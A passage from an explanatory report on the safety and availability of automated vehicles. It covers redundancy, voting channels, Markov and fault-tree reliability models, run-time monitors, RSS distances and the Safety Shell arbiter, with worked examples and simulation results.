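|---|---|---|---|
| Campean and colleagues | Workshop of 27 people, 2019 | Reliability of complex systems | One priority, for a given mission |
| Hemphill | Research report, 2022 | Electronic controls and the ADS | Central, as behaviour after a fault |
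| Troubitsyna and colleagues | Seminar of 38 people, 2024 | Safety of systems that use AI | Indirect remarks only |
| Steiner | Talk based largely on discussions with four colleagues, 2026 | Dependability and security | A later challenge, for whole fleets |

These uses correspond roughly to the availability of components, journeys and services, so progress on one priority does not guarantee progress on the others. "Safety versus availability" and "global reliability model" are convenient labels for problems that the experts described in other words. Neither phrase appears in the Bradford paper, the Dagstuhl report or Steiner's slides.

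Agreement among these groups is useful evidence of what specialists find difficult, but it is a limited guide to what would help most. The groups are small and largely self-selected. IWASS, a workshop on the safety, reliability and security of autonomous systems held in Cracow in June 2024, had 30 participants, all invited. Reliability and safety specialists can be expected to ask for more research in their own fields. Robotaxi operators, who see the most unplanned stops, have had little part in the discussions.

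Recent literature reviews cover more material but address narrower questions. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) examines 51 papers from 2018 to 2023 on the dangers that ISO 21448 addresses, those from functions that work as built. The standard covers a needless stop only if the stop creates a risk of harm. *The DevSafeOps Dilemma* (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025) examines a different conflict, between rapid software development and safety, and groups the difficulties into 11 clusters.

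Nouri and colleagues see rapid updates as a way to keep a vehicle safe, because developers can respond quickly when cars on the road encounter unforeseen situations. The Bradford participants saw updates as a cause of ageing. The Dagstuhl group found the same tension between security engineers, who need frequent updates to counter new attacks, and safety engineers, who traditionally prefer to change as little as possible. An update can repair one weakness and introduce another. To find out which effect is larger, an operator would have to record failures and stops separately for each software version.

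Two works from 2026 come closer to addressing the reliability of whole vehicles and fleets. *Automated vehicles* (2026) links a more reliable ADS to fewer minimal risk manoeuvres (MRMs), and recommends starting the analysis with generic failure data and replacing them with specific data later. This would partly address Hillman's complaint about handbook figures. Piancastelli, Giusti and De Santis, in *Reliability-Driven Design Principles for Modern Automotive Systems*, argue that the car industry validates components without considering how their failures add up across millions of vehicles. A failure that occurs once in 100 million hours of driving would occur about once in 27 years in a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis that each drive ten hours a day, but every ten days among ten million private cars that each drive one hour a day. Piancastelli and colleagues use "global" reliability to mean the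 reliability of a worldwide fleet of cars, most of which have drivers.

They also recommend simpler electronics, and argue that a few computers that each perform several tasks can be more reliable than many separate ones, as long as safety-critical functions remain isolated. Steiner would ideally run the main units of the driving system on separate computers of different designs, so that one error cannot disable them all. These recommendations can conflict. For example, ten separate computers that each fail once in 100,000 hours produce a failure somewhere in the car every 10,000 hours, while a single computer of the same quality running all ten functions fails once in 100,000 hours. If more than one in ten of the separate computers' failures would end a journey, the single computer causes fewer stops. It may still be more dangerous, because its failure would disable all ten functions at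 once.

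## How much redundancy lets a vehicle keep driving after a fault?

A single failure must not disable every function of a driverless car, so developers add redundancy, meaning spare parts or channels that take over when others fail. A channel is a chain of hardware and software that can reach a driving decision on its own. How much redundancy a vehicle needs depends on what it must still do after a fault, since pulling over takes less working equipment than finishing the journey.

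### Which parts need a backup

*Trends in Vehicle Motion Control for Automated Driving on Public Roads* (Klomp, Jonasson and colleagues, 2019) describes the changes that steering, braking and power supply need. The team, from Volvo, two universities and the chipmaker Infineon, gives a target of at most one failure per 100 million hours (10⁻⁸ per hour) for functions whose loss could easily kill, such as steering on a motorway. Steering can use two motors, or one motor with two separate sets of windings. Each motor or set of windings needs its own electronics, power supply and data connection. The car also needs a second way to apply the brakes. If the steering fails completely, the car can still turn to some extent by braking the wheels on one side.

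An ordinary car has one 12-volt battery, which an alternator or a voltage converter keeps charged. If the charging fails, the battery can run flat within 20 minutes, which is long enough to reach a motorway exit but not to finish many journeys. Klomp and colleagues therefore call for two supply paths, each with its own battery, and switches that can separate the paths when one develops a fault. Even that design did not meet the target in 2019, because batteries and converters failed too often.

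According to Klomp and colleagues, ISO 26262 allows two options once a vehicle has reached a safe state after a fault. The ADS can switch off, or the vehicle can keep driving without a time limit in a narrower operational design domain (ODD), where the remaining hardware is good enough for the hazards it may meet. For example, a car with weakened brakes might finish its trip on low-speed streets.

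### How many channels should have to agree?

Sensors and computers can also fail by giving a wrong answer. Suppose the channels err independently, and each misses a real danger with probability p and raises a false alarm in a safe situation with probability q.

If either of two channels can stop the vehicle, it misses a danger only when both channels miss it, which has probability p². It avoids a false alarm only when neither channel raises one, so the probability of a false alarm is 1 − (1 − q)² = 2q − q², or about 2q. If both channels must agree to stop the vehicle, the probability is about 2p for a miss and q² for a false alarm. With three channels and a majority vote, the vehicle misses a danger when two or all three channels miss it, which has probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³. By the same reasoning, the probability of a false alarm is 3q² − 2q³.

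With p = 0.001 and q = 0.01, the results are:

| Rule for stopping | Misses per million dangers | False alarms per million safe situations |
|---|---|---|
| One channel decides | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Either of two | 1 | 19,900 |
| Both of two | 1,999 | 100 |
| Two of three | 3 | 298 |

Using two channels instead of one reduces either false alarms or misses but roughly doubles the other. Majority voting among three channels reduces both, which makes it attractive when safety and availability both matter. If one of the three fails, a vehicle that keeps driving on the other two loses this advantage and has either 67 times as many false alarms or 667 times as many misses as it had with three.

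### Calculating reliability with a Markov model

The voting formulas apply to a single decision. To find out how long the equipment lasts, engineers often use a Markov model, which tracks the probability of each combination of working and failed parts. *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems* (Julitz, Tordeux and Löwer, 2022) applies this method to a computer with up to four control units and three sensors (a camera, a radar and a lidar). It assumes a failure rate λ_M of 10⁻⁴ per hour for each control unit and λ_S of 10⁻⁵ per hour for each sensor.

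The calculation begins with a list of states. With three control units and three sensors, each state is a pair (m, s), where m control units and s sensors still work, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 states. The next step is to set the rates of movement between them. Only one part can fail at any instant, and Julitz and colleagues allow no repairs, so the system can leave (3, 3) only for (2, 3), at rate 3λ_M, or for (3, 2), at rate 3λ_S. Each state then has an equation that balances arrivals against departures:

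dP(3,3)/dt = −(3λ_M + 3λ_S) P(3,3)

dP(2,3)/dt = 3λ_M P(3,3) − (2λ_M + 3λ_S) P(2,3)

and so on. A computer solves all 16 equations, starting with every part working. Reliability at time t is the total probability of the states in which the design still functions. If it needs two parts of each kind, those states are (3, 3), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (2, 2).

Solving the equations for three of the designs gives these chances of failure:

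| Design | Within 10 hours | Within 1,000 hours | Within 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor, one control unit | 1 in 910 | 10% | 67% |
| Two of three sensors, two of three control units | 1 in 330,000 | 2.6% | 70% |
| Two of three sensors, two of four control units | 1 in 29 million | 0.4% | 54% |

Over a ten-hour shift, the design with three control units is about 360 times less likely to fail than the one without redundancy. After about 8,100 hours without repair, it is more likely to have failed, because most control units have broken down by then and it needs two working units instead of one. Redundancy therefore helps in the long run only if someone finds and replaces failed parts.

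Julitz and colleagues found that designs in which any one surviving unit is enough were the most reliable. They rejected these designs for lacking a majority vote to reveal a wrong answer, and recommended more research on designs that need two of four control units. They also concluded that a car that needs two working sensors gains little from having a third. That is roughly true over thousands of hours, but on a ten-hour shift the car with only two sensors is about 6,000 times as likely to fail as the car with three.

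They also compared putting all control units in one electronic module with spreading them over several. They judged a single module more reliable, but several modules more robust against common-cause failures because the modules can differ in design. They did not calculate this gain in robustness, since their curves all assume independent failures.

### When the order of failures matters

A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works down through AND and OR gates to the component failures that could cause it. Ordinary fault trees ignore the order of failures, but that order matters for backups. For example, a fallback computer is useless if the switch that activates it breaks before the changeover, whereas a break afterwards has no effect. Dynamic fault trees add gates for such sequences and for spares that cannot wear out until they switch on.

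In *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019), Ghadhab, Junges and colleagues from BMW and RWTH Aachen University build fault trees with three layers. The top layer contains the combinations of lost functions that make the car follow an unsafe path. The middle layer covers how each function fails, through wrong input or broken hardware, and the bottom layer covers faults inside computers and data connections. Software joins the layers according to which computer runs which function, then converts the tree into a Markov model and calculates the probabilities. The largest tree had 305 elements, and its Markov model had 5.2 million states.

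For illustration, they assumed failure rates of 10⁻⁷ per hour for each sensor, actuator and ordinary control unit. The main driving computers had 10⁻⁵ per hour for permanent faults and 10⁻⁴ for passing ones, and their self-checks covered between 60% and 99.9% of faults. Most designs had four actuators, all of which had to work. Over 10,000 hours without repair, the results were:

| Design | Chance of unsafe failure | Chance of losing full function |
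|---|---|---|
| Normal path and reduced safety path on one computer | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Three voting channels | 1.6% | No degraded mode |
| Normal path, with safety path running on two further computers | 1.0% | 5.2% |
| Main path, with fallback switched off until needed | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Five computers, seven actuators | 1.7% | 5.8% |
| Eight computers, seven actuators | 1.7% | 9.8% |

The two safest designs are equally safe, but the one with a constantly running safety path is three times as likely as the other to lose full function. Going from five computers to eight made the car no safer and raised the chance of losing full function from 5.8% to 9.8%, because each added computer can also fail. A safety calculation alone would not show either difference.

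Even the safest designs fail about once per million hours, 100 times the limit that ISO 26262 sets for this function. The combined failure rate of the four actuators alone is 40 times the limit, so adding computers could not bring a design within it. Ghadhab and colleagues stress that their rates do not describe any BMW system, but in any car, extra computers cannot make up for a weak part that has no backup.

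In both of the safest designs, an hour of driving after losing a channel was on average about as dangerous as an ordinary hour. This favours letting the car finish its trip, although the calculation covers only hardware faults and assumes that the software has no errors of its own.

### Drive on or stop at the first fault

Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems*, from the University of Florence and the company TTTech Auto, compared four designs for a Level 4 motorway car:

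- **Voting:** three channels drive in parallel and the majority decides.
- **Shared monitor:** one monitor checks both the main driving system and a fallback.
- **Separate monitors:** the main system and the fallback each have their own.
- **AD-EYE:** a simple supervisor sets limits for the main channel and can hand over to a fallback that nothing checks.

The assumed failure rate was 10⁻⁵ per hour for complex parts and 10⁻⁶ for simple ones such as voters. In the baseline, 12.5% of complex-part failures had a common cause, and 30% produced wrong output rather than none. If no channel could decide, the car carried out a stored minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM), which succeeded 85% of the time.

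The designs ranked differently on safety and reliability. Over 35,000 hours, the design with separate monitors was the safest, but the voting design kept cars running longest, provided its channels seldom disagreed. The shared-monitor design responds to any single failure with an emergency manoeuvre, which kept its safety steady but ended journeys early. It was less safe and less reliable than the design with separate monitors, so stopping more readily does not always make a car safer. Over an unlimited time, however, AD-EYE and the shared-monitor design were the most likely to end in a safe stop, because the designs that kept driving eventually suffered another failure.

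Drago and colleagues allowed no repairs, and 35,000 hours is almost ten years of driving ten hours a day, so the long-run ranking matters little for a fleet that repairs its cars overnight. They also had no measured failure rates for these designs and did not check the results against real vehicles.

Whether a car must drive on or stop after a fault also determines what hardware it needs. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) models a hypothetical Level 4 car with 18 main components, including eight sensors. When the car had to keep driving after sensor faults, it fell short in six cases. It did worst at measuring the speed of objects ahead in fog after a radar failure. The same car passed when it only had to complete a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) after losing its cameras, lidars or radars.

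A developer can use less hardware by accepting more stops. Ferreira and Fallahi found savings of up to about 5.5% of lifetime cost, but they left out the costs of towing, interrupted trips and idle cars, so their model cannot show whether the saving is worth the lost availability.

### What aviation adds

Fly-by-wire airliners, in which computers link the pilot to the control surfaces, have faced this problem for decades. According to a 2020 column in Communications of the ACM, the US Federal Aviation Administration first wanted these computers to be as reliable as the wings, which meant they should never fail. Engineers could not design to that requirement. In 1974 the agency settled on a probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for any failure that would prevent safe flight and landing.

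A car has an easier task than an aircraft in one respect, because after a fault its controls need to keep working only until it reaches a safe place, while an aircraft's must last until landing. The column's closest comparison is with the automatic landing systems of the early 1970s, which had to tolerate any single failure for the few minutes of an approach.

Aircraft makers also use redundancy to keep flights on schedule. The Boeing 777 has three flight computers, each with three independent sets of processors and power supplies, called lanes. FlightGlobal reported that an airline can operate the aircraft indefinitely with one of the nine lanes out of action, and for some days with two out if they are in different computers. Aviation Today's *Boeing Integrated Avionics Takes Another Step Forward* (2003) describes a requirement for another set of the aircraft's electronics that up to 99.9%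 of departures could still go ahead for ten days after any failure.

A robotaxi operator could use a fourth control unit in the same way. At the failure rates that Julitz and colleagues assumed, a car that has lost one of its four units has a 1 in 330,000 chance of failing during its next ten-hour shift, so the operator could wait for a quiet day to repair it.

Operating with a failed unit depends on knowing that it has failed and having someone to replace it. Airlines have mechanics, trained crews and a list of the equipment that may be broken at take-off. A robotaxi fleet with a depot could copy much of this, but a private owner is unlikely to inspect a car before each drive. Klomp and colleagues add that industries with long experience of redundancy often lack the cost pressure of carmaking. Certification also differs, because carmakers certify their own compliance with the relevant standards,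 according to the column in Communications of the ACM. The aviation target covers flight controls, which don't perform perception tasks such as recognising a pedestrian at night.

### When one cause disables several channels

All the gains from voting were calculated on the assumption that channels fail independently. Suppose instead that 5% of each channel's errors have a cause that affects every channel at once. With the earlier values of p and q, a two-out-of-three vote then misses about 53 dangers per million instead of three, and raises about 770 false alarms instead of 298. All channels share 50 of those misses, so a fourth or fifth channel would not remove them.

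Besides a power fault, a common cause of failure may be an error in software that all channels run, or a difficult scene. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of a stationary object that radar and lidar both miss because the software cannot separate it from its background. Fraunhofer's *Architectures for Safe Automated Driving* (2024), which covers an industry working group's comparison of designs, also lists achieving independence between channels as a key challenge.

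A result from Drago and colleagues seems to contradict this. When they raised the share of common-cause failures from 5% to 20%, their cars ran longer before stopping. They kept each part's total failure rate fixed, so one shared failure replaced several separate ones and failures of any kind became less frequent, which benefits a design that stops at the first failure. The split between safe and unsafe endings hardly changed, but they assumed that voters and other simple parts never share failures.

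The usual defence against common-cause failures is diversity, such as the differently designed computers Steiner recommends. The Space Shuttle had four computers with identical software and a fifth with different software, as Military Embedded Systems explains, while the Airbus A320 has five dissimilar computers running four different programs. Even the A320's diversity has limits. In November 2025, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the aircraft's flight controls. Some 6,000 aircraft, over half the fleet, needed a change, according to Reuters' *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025). Ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025) reported that aircraft without the change by the deadline would be grounded.

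Diverse channels also cost more, since a developer has to write, test and update several programs instead of one. They can disagree even when nothing is broken, because two sound programs may plan different paths through the same traffic. In the model by Drago and colleagues, raising the rate of such disagreements from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ per hour moved the voting design from the top of the reliability ranking to the bottom. For a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day, the higher rate means one disagreement a day on average, and the lower rate one every 100 days.

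## Can a vehicle check its own decisions without stopping too often?

Backup channels protect a car when a component breaks. They help less when every component works as built but the software misses a pedestrian, or predicts that a merging car will wait when it is about to pull out. Hardware self-tests cannot find such a functional insufficiency. A monitor can find it by comparing the car's plan with an estimate of the road scene, but that estimate may also be wrong, and then the car may stop unnecessarily.

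### How often is nothing broken?

Companies that test automated vehicles in California must report disengagements, the occasions when automated driving ends and a human takes over. Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, sorted more than 2,500 of these reports from 2021 by cause. Insufficiencies led to about five times as many disengagements as faults did. Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues (2023), in *The Safety Shell*, put the shares from the same study at 14% for faults and 69% for insufficiencies. The rest includes cases in which the system correctly ended automated driving without any danger, and reports that could not be classified.

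Companies write these reports themselves, often ambiguously, and Fu and colleagues recorded a fault only when a report clearly named one. Every disengagement counts equally, whether it prevented a crash or a minor annoyance, so one company with immature software can dominate the total. Forrai, Neelgundmath and colleagues examined another set of disengagement reports in *Runtime Safety Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles*. In that set, Apple recorded 5,982 disengagements in about 125,000 miles, and Waymo recorded 170 in more than 2.9 million. The 69% figure describes test cars with safety drivers in 2021, so it is a poor guide to why robotaxis stop or crash in 2026.

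Fu and colleagues also watched 32 videos of road tests, totalling just over ten hours, and compared the real road with the picture on the car's display. They found 71 situations in which the system had made an error, none of which showed any sign of a fault. They judged that 62 of these could have become dangerous if the driver had not stepped in or if other road users had behaved differently. Developers published some of the videos and may have chosen favourable drives.

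Test drivers started 89% of the disengagements that Forrai and colleagues examined, and the ADS started the other 11%. Drivers often take over as a precaution, so a driver takeover does not necessarily mean that the ADS missed a danger.

### What can a monitor detect?

A monitor can be very simple while a human supervises. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes BMW's approach to its first Level 3 system, gives the example of a lane-keeping aid. A limiter, which needs no camera, caps the steering force so that the driver can correct the aid's errors. Without an attentive driver, a gentle drift into oncoming traffic can be as deadly as a swerve, so the monitor needs a world model, a representation of the lanes around the car and the positions and predicted movements of nearby objects, including other road users.

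Hanselaar and colleagues surveyed the monitor designs that researchers and companies have proposed. The simplest, a single-channel monitor, checks the planned path against the main system's own world model. It detects planning errors, such as a path too close to a cyclist the system has detected, but it misses any cyclist the main system has missed. The monitor can send the path back for recalculation, which reduces availability only slightly if the planner finds a better one. Hanselaar and colleagues consider this design more suitable for slow vehicles in controlled surroundings.

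Any such check needs a definition of "too close". Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, derives it from a worst case. The car ahead brakes as hard as it can. The car behind keeps accelerating for its whole response time, and then brakes only as hard as it is certain to manage. Forrai and colleagues use the resulting minimum distance as a run-time limit:

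d = d_min + vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / (2b) − w² / (2B)

Here v is the speed of the car behind, T its response time, a its maximum acceleration and b its assured braking. For the car ahead, w is the speed and B the maximum braking, and d_min is a fixed margin.

Suppose two cars are both driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The car behind has a response time of 0.5 seconds, during which it may accelerate at 2 m/s², and the car ahead can brake at up to 8 m/s². With a margin of 2 metres, the car behind needs a gap of 42 metres if it can count on braking at 4 m/s², but only 24 metres at 6 m/s². If another driver moves into the lane 30 metres ahead, the car therefore has to brake only under the 4 m/s² assumption. RSS replaces a probability threshold with physical assumptions, but a developer still has to choose them, and the choice affects how often the car brakes.

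A car that is within its limits now may also be certain to exceed them a second later. Forrai and colleagues therefore count a situation as safe only if a backup controller taking over at that moment could keep the car within its limits from then on. Response delays affect this calculation. The vehicle they measured took 0.3 seconds to begin responding to an acceleration command, and a car at 50 km/h travels about four metres in that time. Their backup controller might stop in the lane, pull into the emergency lane or drive slowly to the nearest garage. These options differ greatly in how much they inconvenience the passenger.

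### Adding a second and third view

A monitor with its own world model can detect objects that the main system has missed. This model is usually simpler than the main system's, which makes it easier to verify. If the planned path conflicts with the monitor's model, the car switches to a fallback planner, often plain emergency braking. However, an object that exists only in the monitor's model causes a hard stop even when the main system is right. Hanselaar and colleagues add that simple braking is a poor fallback on a motorway, because a stop in the fast lane is not a safe state.

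Another design also compares the two world models with each other and activates the fallback when they differ too much. This can reveal an error before it becomes dangerous, such as when the main system has lost track of a parked van that is not yet in the car's way. However, two different sets of sensors never produce identical pictures, and many of the differences are harmless. Of the designs with two views, this one is the most sensitive to early signs of trouble and also the most likely to interrupt a journey needlessly.

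A fused view avoids many of these interruptions. The main planner may use only the space that both world models show as free, so it steers around any object that appears in either model, whether the object is real or a ghost. The car therefore drives more cautiously and makes detours around things that do not exist, and a ghost that fills the whole road would still stop it. The developers must also design the two models to work together, which increases the risk that the models share errors. If the main planner produces a dangerous path despite a correct fused view, the car still has only its simple fallback.

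The last design in the survey adds two safety views to the main one and applies RSS limits to all three. Hanselaar and colleagues base it on proposals by Mobileye and others. If the planned movement breaks a limit in any view, the monitor replaces it with an RSS response such as braking. An object goes unnoticed only if all three views miss it, but a falsely detected object in any one of them can make the car brake. The design still has only one planner, so a car that has braked for an obstacle may be unable to plan a route around it.

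### How the Safety Shell works

These designs respond to a dangerous plan by stopping the car or restricting its movement. Hanselaar and colleagues propose the Safety Shell, which can instead hand control to another channel that can continue the journey. Each channel has its own world model and planner. An arbiter chooses which channel drives, and in their simulations it repeats this choice every tenth of a second.

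The arbiter first checks every channel's path against every channel's world model, which takes nine checks with three channels. For each moment in the next few seconds, it calculates the risk of path j in world model i by adding up all the harmful events E that could occur:

R_ij = Σ P_E,ij × S_E,ij

P is the probability of the event, based on measures such as the time to collision, and S is its severity, based on the expected impact speed. A path is unreasonably risky if R reaches 0.25 in any one of the world models.

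Severity ranges only from 1 to 2 for collisions with vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. A very gentle collision reaches the limit at a probability of 25%, and a probably fatal one at 12.5%. This treats a death as at most twice as bad as a very gentle collision, whereas the decision rule for thresholds would normally call for a much larger difference. The probabilities are rough scores that Hanselaar and colleagues tuned by hand, so the limit does not mean that the car accepts a one-in-eight chance of killing someone.

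The arbiter then calculates each path's last safe intervention time, which is how long the car can follow the path before it must start emergency braking to avoid the unreasonable risk. If the path leads to no such risk, the time is infinite.

Each channel also has a consideration time, which determines how early the arbiter may switch to it when the current path becomes dangerous. A channel that drives comfortably and rarely reports ghosts gets a long consideration time, and a less trusted one gets a short time. Hanselaar and colleagues suggest a first estimate based on how hard the channel should have to brake:

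consideration time = (1/v) × (v² / (2a) − v² / (2a_L))

v is the speed, a is the channel's intended braking and a_L is the braking in an emergency. The bracket gives the extra distance the gentler stop needs, and dividing by v converts it into time. At 20 m/s, an emergency stop at 8 m/s² takes 25 metres. A stop at 3.5 m/s² takes 57.1 metres, which is 32.1 metres more, so the consideration time is about 1.6 seconds. For a channel that may brake at 4.5 m/s², the stop takes 44.4 metres and the consideration time is about 1.0 second. Both times halve at 10 m/s, because consideration time is proportional to speed.

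The arbiter combines these times in three rules. In the simulations, a channel counted as safe if its last safe intervention time was at least 1.9 seconds away:

1. If a safe channel ranks higher than the current one, switch to it, unless the last switch was less than two seconds ago.
2. If the current path is becoming dangerous, switch to the highest-ranked safe channel whose consideration time is at least as long as the time left to intervene.
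3. If neither rule leads to a switch, keep the current channel until only 0.4 seconds are left, then start emergency braking.

One simulation shows how the rules work together. A pedestrian is about to cross the road, but channel 1 places the pedestrian too far from the lane and plans to drive on. Channel 2 has the correct position, and its world model predicts that channel 1's path will become unreasonably risky in 1.8 seconds and that the last chance to intervene safely is in 1.6 seconds. That is longer than channel 2's consideration time of 1.5 seconds, so the arbiter leaves channel 1 in control. A tenth of a second later, 1.5 seconds are left and channel 1 has still not corrected its error, so the arbiter switches to channel 2, which continues the journey safely.

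The short wait protects availability because many ghost objects disappear within a few tenths of a second. Uber's software in Tempe also waited before braking, but for a fixed second after hard braking had already become necessary. The Safety Shell is meant to stop waiting while an emergency stop can still prevent a collision. This works only if at least one world model contains the danger and predicts it early enough.

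If one channel detects a ghost object, the arbiter may give control to that channel even though it is wrong. Its path around the ghost is safe in every world model, while the correct channel's path runs through the ghost. The car makes an unnecessary detour but completes its journey.

### What the simulations found

Hanselaar and colleagues compared six designs: a single channel with no monitor, a monitor with its own view, a fused view, two safety views with RSS limits, and the Safety Shell with two and with three channels. They did not simulate the single-channel monitor or the comparison of two views. They limited the Shell's third channel to 50 km/h to represent a cheaper backup.

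The ten tests are based largely on common types of severe crash. In test 1, the software wrongly predicts that a merging car will stop. It misses a pedestrian or an oncoming vehicle in tests 2 and 3, and places a pedestrian too far away in tests 4 and 5. In tests 6 and 7, it perceives the scene correctly but plans a dangerous path. In test 8, two channels each miss a different object, and tests 9 and 10 involve false detections of pedestrians. Most tests ran at 18 speeds from 8 to 25 m/s (29 to 90 km/h).

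The table shows the results of the first seven tests. Each cell gives the percentage of runs with a collision, then the percentage that reached the goal within a reasonable time.

| Error, and channels that made it | No monitor | Monitor with own view | Fused view | Two safety views with RSS | Shell, two channels | Shell, three channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong prediction, first | 78 / 22 | 0 / 0 | Not tested | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
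| Missed object, first | 100 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 50 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Wrong position, first | 100 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Dangerous path, first | 100 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 50 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Wrong prediction, first two | 78 / 22 | 72 / 0 | Not tested | 0 / 100 | 72 / 28 | 0 / 94 |
| Missed object, first two | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 0 / 50 | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
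| Wrong position, first two | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| Dangerous path, first two | 100 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 50 | 0 / 50 | 0 / 100 |

When only the first channel was wrong, every design with a second view prevented all collisions. The monitor with its own view completed no journeys, while both versions of the Shell completed all of them. In test 1, however, the Shell needed an emergency stop at most speeds before it could drive on.

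The monitor scored zero partly because Hanselaar and colleagues defined it so that it never returned control to the main system after an intervention. The Shell could resume normal driving as soon as a channel offered a safe path. They acknowledge that a monitor could have a similar feature, but left it out because the original proposal did not include one. A real car that brakes for two seconds and then drives on would lose far less availability than the table shows.

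The fused view came closer to the two-channel Shell's performance. It did as well when the first channel missed or misplaced an object, and did worse only when the planner itself was at fault. A developer deciding whether to add a second full planner therefore needs to know how often planning goes wrong. Fu and colleagues found that errors in the world model and in the motion plan were the two most common kinds, both in the California reports and in the videos, so planning errors are too frequent to ignore.

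When two channels made the same perception error, the two-channel Shell crashed as often as the monitor did. The three-channel Shell and the RSS design avoided every collision, but only because the tests always left their third view free of errors. Neither could have handled an error in all three views. Unlike the RSS design, the three-channel Shell could drive around an obstacle. It failed to reach the goal in only one run, at 90 km/h, because its third channel was too slow.

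The ghost pedestrians appeared only in the second channel, so they did not affect the car without a monitor. The other designs performed as follows, with peak braking averaged over all speeds:

| Design | Goal reached, ghost in lane | Peak braking | Goal reached, ghost at left turn | Peak braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor with own view | 0% | 8 m/s² | 0% | 8 m/s² |
| Fused view | 100% | 0.6 m/s² | 100% | 3.5 m/s² |
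| Two safety views with RSS | 0% | 8 m/s² | 89% | 8 m/s² |
| Shell, two or three channels | 100% | 0.2 m/s² | 100% | 3.6 m/s² |

With either the fused view or the Shell, the car hardly braked for the ghost in the lane. It braked harder at the left turn, but because of the turn rather than the ghost, since the car without a monitor braked about as hard there. For false alarms of this kind, sharing information with the planner worked as well as adding a second planner.

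Hanselaar and colleagues also repeated tests 2 and 3 with the first channel missing the object throughout and the second detecting it only 0.1 to 1.1 seconds before impact. The two-channel Shell avoided more collisions than the monitor because it could brake along the second channel's evasive path instead of braking straight ahead. The Shell did about as well as the fused view. In test 8, where two channels each missed a different object, all five designs with more than one view avoided a crash, and the fused view gave the smoothest ride.

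The percentages do not estimate how often such cars would crash, because each test begins with a deliberately inserted error, and most of these errors last for the whole run. Apart from that error, every world model predicts all movements correctly for three seconds, and the simplified safety views are as accurate as the main one, which favours the designs that depend on those simplified views. The risk limit of 0.25 is the experimenter's judgement of what is unreasonable. Hanselaar and colleagues warn against generalising from ten scenarios to all driving.

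The simulated drives also did not test one part of the design. The arbiter is supposed to shorten a channel's consideration time when its recent paths have repeatedly come close to danger, but the drives were too short for this and the feature was switched off.

Crowded streets may be the hardest case for the Shell. A path has to be acceptable in every world model, so each added channel increases the chance that a falsely detected object blocks the way. At a busy junction, every possible movement may look too risky in at least one model, and the car would not move. Hanselaar and colleagues suggest giving less weight to objects that probably do not exist, or asking a remote operator once the car has stopped, but they left both ideas to future work.

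### Can different driving systems cover each other's errors?

The Safety Shell is useful only if its channels tend to fail at different times. Fu and colleagues tested this assumption on Baidu's Apollo, Autoware.Auto and comma.ai's openpilot, three driving programs. They ran each program in simulated traffic while a script drove the car, so that all three received the same scenes.

The programs made 42 errors in total. Apollo missed 2 objects, Autoware.Auto missed 4 and openpilot missed 17. Apollo was the most capable, but the others were sometimes right when it was wrong. For example, Apollo detected a fast cyclist only after the bicycle had crossed the car's path, while Autoware.Auto had tracked the cyclist from the edge of the junction. Apollo also wrongly predicted that an oncoming truck would cross the car's path, which could have caused needless emergency braking.

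These cases show that different programs can complement each other, but not that switching between them would have made the drive safer. None of the programs controlled the car, so their decisions had no consequences. Two of them were also not intended for city streets, since the version of Autoware.Auto was for parking and openpilot is for motorways. They reported four ghost objects between them, which an arbiter would also have had to handle. When the graphics processor was overloaded, the software dropped video frames and missed objects, so channels that share a computer could make such errors together.

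Fu and colleagues then proposed Daruma, a general design built around cross-channel analysis. It collects each channel's world model and planned path and checks every path against every model. It then calculates a safety score for each channel from these checks, how far the channels agree, and which channel best suits the current conditions. An arbiter uses the scores, together with measures such as comfort, to choose which channel drives. The Shell's risk calculation is one way to produce such a score.

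Cross-checking can give a better answer than a majority vote. In an example from Fu and colleagues, two of three channels detect a child crossing the street, but two of three plan to drive on. A vote on the plans would send the car towards the child, whereas checking the plans against all three world models reveals the danger. Plans can also disagree when both are safe, as when one channel plans to pass an obstacle on the left and another on the right. The car then has no reason to stop.

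Terechko, Fu and colleagues write on the website of the chipmaker NXP that Daruma's benefits come from a changing balance between safety and availability, since the arbiter can switch channels even when there is no fault. Several NXP engineers helped develop the design, and the company would profit from cars that need more computing channels.

*Evaluation of the Safety Shell Architecture for Automated Driving* (2024) later tested the Safety Shell in a more realistic simulator and in a much larger number of unusual situations. The Shell was significantly safer and more available than any of its channels alone. This is better evidence than the ten scripted tests, but a comparison with single channels does not show whether the Shell is better than a fused view, which needs only one full planner.

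Hanselaar and colleagues point out that nobody has a good way to measure how different two driving systems are, or how many unknown errors they share. Without that measurement, a developer cannot say how many channels are enough. The industry working group whose comparison of designs Fraunhofer covers has chosen, as one of its next topics, how to argue that subsystems are sufficiently independent.

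### When the monitor itself is the problem

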